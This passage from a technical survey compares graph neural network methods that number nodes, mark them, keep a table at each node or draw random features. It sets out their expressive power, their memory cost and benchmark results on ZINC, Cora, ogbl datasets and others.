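The original molecules differ in one atom. With the full ordering they differ in three, even if we match the two outer carbons numbered 2, but with the weak ordering they still differ in one. This is consistent with the weak ordering's much smaller loss of accuracy on NCI1.

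The weak ordering requires some extra network depth. In a larger molecule, two carbons with different surroundings may both remain unnumbered, and the network then needs several rounds of message passing to tell them apart. The weak ordering also inherits the full ordering's arbitrary choices on graphs where the full ordering isn't canonical.

### Numbering small neighbourhoods

EGONN, the pattern-finding architecture of Pellizzoni and colleagues described earlier, numbers the nodes in each node's neighbourhood separately and outputs yes if it detects the pattern in any neighbourhood. The size of the neighbourhoods depends on the pattern's radius, the distance from its most central node to the node furthest from it. The radius is 1 for a triangle and 2 for a five-node ring. If each neighbourhood contains everything within that radius of its node, a one-layer network with suitable weights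 is always correct, because any occurrence of the pattern lies entirely within the neighbourhood of its central node.

The earlier bound, that the network's VC dimension is at most the number of different numbered pieces, has a short proof. If the network can label a set of graphs in every possible way, then for each graph in the set it can output yes for that graph and no for all the others. Some piece of that graph must then give a yes, and this piece can't occur in any other graph in the set. Since each graph has such a piece, the set can't contain more graphs than there are numbered pieces.

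Memory grows with the total size of the pieces. If every node has three neighbours, a piece of radius 2 has at most ten nodes, so the pieces of a 1,000-node graph contain at most 10,000 nodes in total. But if one node is joined to all the others, every piece of radius 2 is the whole graph, and the total is a million. The design is also limited to patterns whose radius is known in advance, and it can't check a global property such as whether the graph is connected.

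### Marking every node in turn

Individualisation-refinement no longer needs an arbitrary choice if the network marks each node in turn, as in Soeteman and ten Cate's hierarchical ego networks. For each node $v$, an inner network runs on a copy of the graph in which only $v$ has a mark, and $v$'s resulting vector becomes an additional feature of $v$. An outer network then runs on the original graph with these features. One level of marking separates a triangle from the hexagon, because the mark can return to $v$ after exactly three steps only in the triangle. At depth 2, the inner network is itself a depth-1 hierarchical ego network, so two nodes carry marks at once.

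The output is exactly invariant. At depth $d$, the networks can distinguish all graphs that individualisation-refinement distinguishes with $d$ marks, but none that networks on groups of $d + 2$ nodes cannot. At depth $n$, they distinguish all graphs of up to $n$ nodes. On the strongly regular graphs, networks of depth 1 did no better than chance, as the theory predicts, while networks of depth 2 distinguished the graphs and generalised to new copies.

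Running time limits the depth, because a graph of 1,000 nodes has 1,000 marked copies at depth 1 and a million at depth 2. The model can process the copies one after another, so it stores only $(d+1)n$ node vectors at a time during prediction, but training usually has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of all copies. Soeteman and ten Cate therefore also restrict each copy to the nodes within a radius $r$ of the marked one.

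On ZINC, where the target depends partly on the rings in a molecule, the radius mattered more than the depth. At depth 1, the mean error was 0.191 with radius 1, 0.189 with radius 2 and 0.149 with radius 3. A six-membered ring fits entirely within radius 3 of any of its nodes but not within radius 2, which probably explains the improvement at radius 3. Increasing the depth to 2 at radius 3 lowered the error further, to 0.140. In the same experiment, a plain GIN had an error of 0.193, a network with Tinhofer orderings 0.199 and one with random identifiers 0.226.

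### A table at every node

Structural message passing also keeps track of every node separately, but within a single network. In *Building powerful and equivariant graph neural networks with structural message-passing*, Vignac, Loukas and Frossard (2020) give each node a table with one row for every node of the graph. Row $j$ of node $i$'s table holds the information $i$ has received about $j$. At the start, only row $i$ is filled, with a 1 and $i$'s own features.

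Suppose in each round every node replaces its table with the sum of its neighbours' tables. After three rounds, row $j$ of node $i$'s table is the number of three-step walks between $i$ and $j$. A node's row for itself is then 2 in the triangles, one for each direction around the triangle, and 0 in the hexagon. The trained networks use learned functions instead of plain sums, but these functions must treat all rows alike, apart from the node's own. Changing the identifiers therefore reorders the rows of every table without changing their contents, and the final pooling ignores the order of the rows, so the output is the same under every assignment. This is consistent with the theorem that invariant layers remove all the power of identifiers, because the tables inside the network do change with the assignment.

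Vignac and colleagues also prove that such tables can hold the complete structure of any graph of limited diameter and degree. Their proof gives each node a vector, with two vectors perpendicular exactly when their nodes are joined. But an equivariant network can't always produce such vectors. For example, if a hub is joined to all six nodes of a hexagon, rotating the hexagon leaves the graph unchanged, so the hub's table must have identical rows for all six nodes and can't show which of them are neighbours. The result therefore concerns how much the tables can hold, and exactly equivariant networks may be weaker. In particular, PPGN, the network on pairs of nodes from the EXP experiments, can approximate the faster of the two versions that Vignac and colleagues built, so that version can be no more powerful than PPGN.

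Experiments on detecting rings of six nodes in graphs of 56 nodes give the most direct evidence in this literature that symmetric processing saves training examples:

| Training graphs | GIN with random identifiers | Structural message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65.8% | 87.7% |
| 500 | 70.8% | 97.4% |
| 1,000 | 80.6% | 97.6% |
| 5,000 | 96.4% | 99.5% |

The symmetric network did better with 500 training graphs than GIN with 5,000. This result agrees with both papers' theory, but the two networks also differ in how much they store, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference. With 10,000 training graphs, structural message passing scored at least 99.9% for every combination of ring length and graph size. It was less reliable on graphs larger than those in training. When trained to find eight-node rings in 50-node graphs, it scored 79.5% on 72-node graphs, while a GIN without identifiers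 scored 88.8%.

For a graph of 1,000 nodes and 64 four-byte numbers per row, the tables take up 256 megabytes per layer, a thousand times as much as a plain network uses and a thousandth of what a network on triples uses. Distant nodes can share an identifier if no node receives messages from both. With three neighbours per node and two layers, 46 identifiers are enough for a graph of any size. But the number required grows so fast with depth that this guarantee is useless for the 12 layers that Vignac and colleagues used on molecules.

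### Making the noise channels interchangeable

Storing a table at every node requires too many computing resources for large graphs. Wang and Zhang therefore use a smaller symmetry in their network, ENGNN. Reordering the $C$ channels of random numbers never changes the network's output, but drawing new numbers still can.

Each node $i$ has an ordinary vector $x_i$ and, for each channel $k$, a vector $z_{i,k}$ that starts as a random number. One layer updates them as follows:

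$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde z_{i,k} &= \big[z_{i,k},\ \psi(\{\!\{z_{j,k} : j \in V\}\!\})\big]\\
\tilde x_i &= \big[x_i,\ \phi(\{\!\{\tilde z_{i,k} : k = 1, \dots, C\}\!\})\big]\\
y_i &= \varphi(\{\!\{\tilde x_j : j \in N(i)\}\!\})\\
x_i' &= g(y_i, \tilde x_i), \qquad z_{i,k}' = h(y_i, \tilde x_i, \tilde z_{i,k})
\end{aligned}
$$

All five functions are learned. The first line names each channel by attaching a summary of the whole channel to each of its entries. Suppose three nodes draw (0.2, 0.7), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1). Without names, the first two nodes have the same unordered set of numbers. If $\psi$ adds up each channel, the channels get the names 1.4 and 1.0. The first node then has 0.2 in channel 1.4 and 0.7 in channel 1.0, while the second has these values swapped.

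Wang and Zhang prove that, for any two different graphs, some choice of weights gives them different outputs. The same weights work for any noise, provided that all nodes have different noise and no two channels contain the same set of numbers. The output for a given graph is invariant in expectation. Running time still grows in proportion to the number of edges. On ZINC, an epoch took 4.8 seconds and 0.62 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.4 seconds and 0.24 gigabytes for an ordinary message-passing network. SSWL, a more expressive network, took 45 seconds and 3.9 gigabytes.

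The table lists scores for ENGNN and the two networks compared earlier: ENGNN with its noise set to zero, and an ordinary network with noise.

| Dataset | Zero noise | Ordinary network with noise | ENGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, subject of an article | 87.4% | 20.1% | 88.9% |
| Chameleon, class of a page | 67.2% | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| ogbl-collab, collaborations | 62.8% | 7.4% | 63.7% |
| ogbl-ppa, links between proteins | 5.6% | 39.9% | 45.0% |
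| ogbl-ddi, drug interactions | 24.8% | 23.1% | 77.6% |
| density of a group of nodes (F1) | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.992 |
| em-user, class of a group (F1) | 0.641 | 0.896 | 0.902 |
| ogbg-molhiv (ROC area) | 78.3% | 77.7% | 78.5% |

ENGNN avoided the collapse on Cora and ogbl-collab, and it did better than its noise-free version on every real dataset. The gains varied widely and were largest on some of the link and node-group tasks. The average gain on the eight node-level datasets was about one point, and the gain on ogbg-molhiv was well within the variation between runs. In a separate test, ENGNN counted all nine small patterns with an error below 0.01, while the ordinary network with noise did so for only one.

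These results show that ENGNN can use noise without being harmed by it, but the interchangeable channels may not be the reason, because the ordinary network differs from ENGNN in many other ways. A fairer test would keep the rest of ENGNN and process the channels in a fixed order.

### Estimating shared neighbours

To predict links, the network may need identifiers only to count the neighbours two nodes share. The triangle test described earlier computes this count exactly by taking the dot product of two sums of one-hot identifiers, but each identifier needs as many entries as there are nodes. MPLP, from *Pure Message Passing Can Estimate Common Neighbor for Link Prediction* (2023), replaces the one-hot identifiers with shorter random vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

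Suppose each random vector has 1,000 entries of equal size with random signs, scaled to length 1. For two nodes with ten neighbours each, three of them shared, the estimated number of shared neighbours is 3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The error grows with the number of neighbours. For two hubs with 1,000 neighbours each, the standard deviation is about 32, which is too large to detect small overlaps.

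The inner products stay the same if we rotate all the random vectors together, and Wang and Zhang point out that this is a larger symmetry than reordering channels. As the vectors gain dimensions, the estimate also converges to the true count, so redrawing them changes it less. MPLP is limited in that it has to propagate the random vectors linearly and is designed for link prediction. Its paper reports better results than the leading link-prediction models on benchmark datasets.

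### From noise to positions

A random vector can also become a description of where each node lies in the graph. *Graph Positional Encoding via Random Feature Propagation* repeatedly multiplies the random features by a matrix $S$ that describes the edges:

$$a^{(0)} = r, \qquad a^{(p)} = \mathrm{normalise}\big(S\,a^{(p-1)}\big).$$

The network receives all the steps $a^{(0)}, a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(P)}$ as node features. The best normalisation makes the columns of $a^{(p)}$ perpendicular to each other. As $p$ grows, these columns then converge to the main eigenvectors of $S$, vectors that $S$ only stretches or shrinks. Except for their signs, these eigenvectors depend on the graph and not on the random start.

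Convergence requires the main eigenvalues to have different sizes, and symmetric graphs often violate this condition. For the hexagon with a common choice of $S$, the eigenvalues are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 0, 0 and −1/3. Because 2/3 occurs twice, the second and third columns still depend on the random start. The network also receives the raw random numbers in $a^{(0)}$, which preserves the universality of random features but still lets the network respond to arbitrary values.

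The early steps are useful too. If $r$ contains random signs and $S$ is the adjacency matrix $A$, the product of $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ without normalisation is $r^\top A^3 r$. Its expected value is six times the number of triangles, which is 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the hexagon. One draw has a standard deviation of about 15, so separating the two graphs reliably requires averaging around 100 draws.

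Compared with raw random features, the best propagated version raised the ROC area on ogbg-molhiv from 76.0% to 80.6% and accuracy on Squirrel from 34.4% to 55.0%. Propagating the original node features instead of random ones gave 46.9% on Squirrel, so the random start was useful. Each propagation step needs only one pass over the edges plus the normalisation, but the best version for both datasets also learns a matrix $S$ with a score for every pair of nodes, which takes a lot of computation and memory on large graphs.

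PEARL, from *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), learns the propagation itself. It passes each of $M$ random draws $z^{(m)}$ through the same network, and pools the results into one encoding per node. A successor, *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026), uses the same encoder to help language models reason about graphs. It writes one layer as

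$$P^{(m)} = \sigma\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} H_k\, z^{(m)\top} S^k\Big],$$

where $H_k$ contains learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The nonlinearity is essential if the pooling takes an average. Since the random numbers have mean zero, any linear function of them averages out to zero as well.

With a ReLU, the average retains information about the graph. Take $S = A$ and weights that compute $z^\top(A + A^2)$. In a triangle, every node then holds twice the sum of all three random numbers, which has variance 12. In the hexagon, the variance is 8. The average ReLU output is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.38 for the triangles and 1.13 for the hexagon. With 400 draws, the error at each node is typically about 0.1, whatever the size of the graph. In PEARL's sample analysis, the number of draws needed likewise doesn't depend on graph size. The encoding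 is invariant in the limit of many draws, and its running time grows with $M$. On molecules and social networks, PEARL consistently did better than encodings based on counts of small patterns.

Random searches offer another way to use randomness. Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025), in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning*, turn a graph into sequences by exploring it in random order, following each path as far as possible before turning back. Every search visits all nodes but uses only some of the edges. If no node has more than $d$ neighbours, $m$ searches together cover all edges of a connected graph with probability at least $1 - \delta$, as long as

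$$m \geq \frac{\ln(|E|/\delta)}{\ln\big(d/(d-1)\big)}.$$

For a molecule with 36 bonds and at most four per atom, 23 searches are enough for 95% probability, and for one with 3,600 bonds, 39 are enough. With a sufficiently powerful sequence model, the method can approximate any continuous function of such sparse graphs, but it is invariant only in expectation. On molecules and proteins, it matched or beat networks based on random walks while using up to 16 times fewer sequences.

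### The methods on one dataset

Four of these methods have results on the smaller ZINC dataset, each with a comparison network from the same paper. The figures are mean errors.

| Method | Exactly invariant? | Comparison network | Raw random features | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural message passing | yes | 0.189 | not tested | 0.138 |
| Hierarchical, depth 2, radius 3 | yes | 0.193 | 0.226 | 0.140 |
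| ENGNN | no | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.114 |
| Random feature propagation | no | 0.163 | 0.162 | 0.111 |

Every method did better than its comparison network, by 13% to 32%. The two exactly invariant methods have the highest errors, but this is weak evidence about the effect of invariance, because the comparison networks differ from one another by more than most of the methods gain. Even with its noise set to zero, ENGNN did better than structural message passing and the hierarchical network. CIN, which builds the rings of a molecule into its architecture, had an error of 0.079 without any identifiers.
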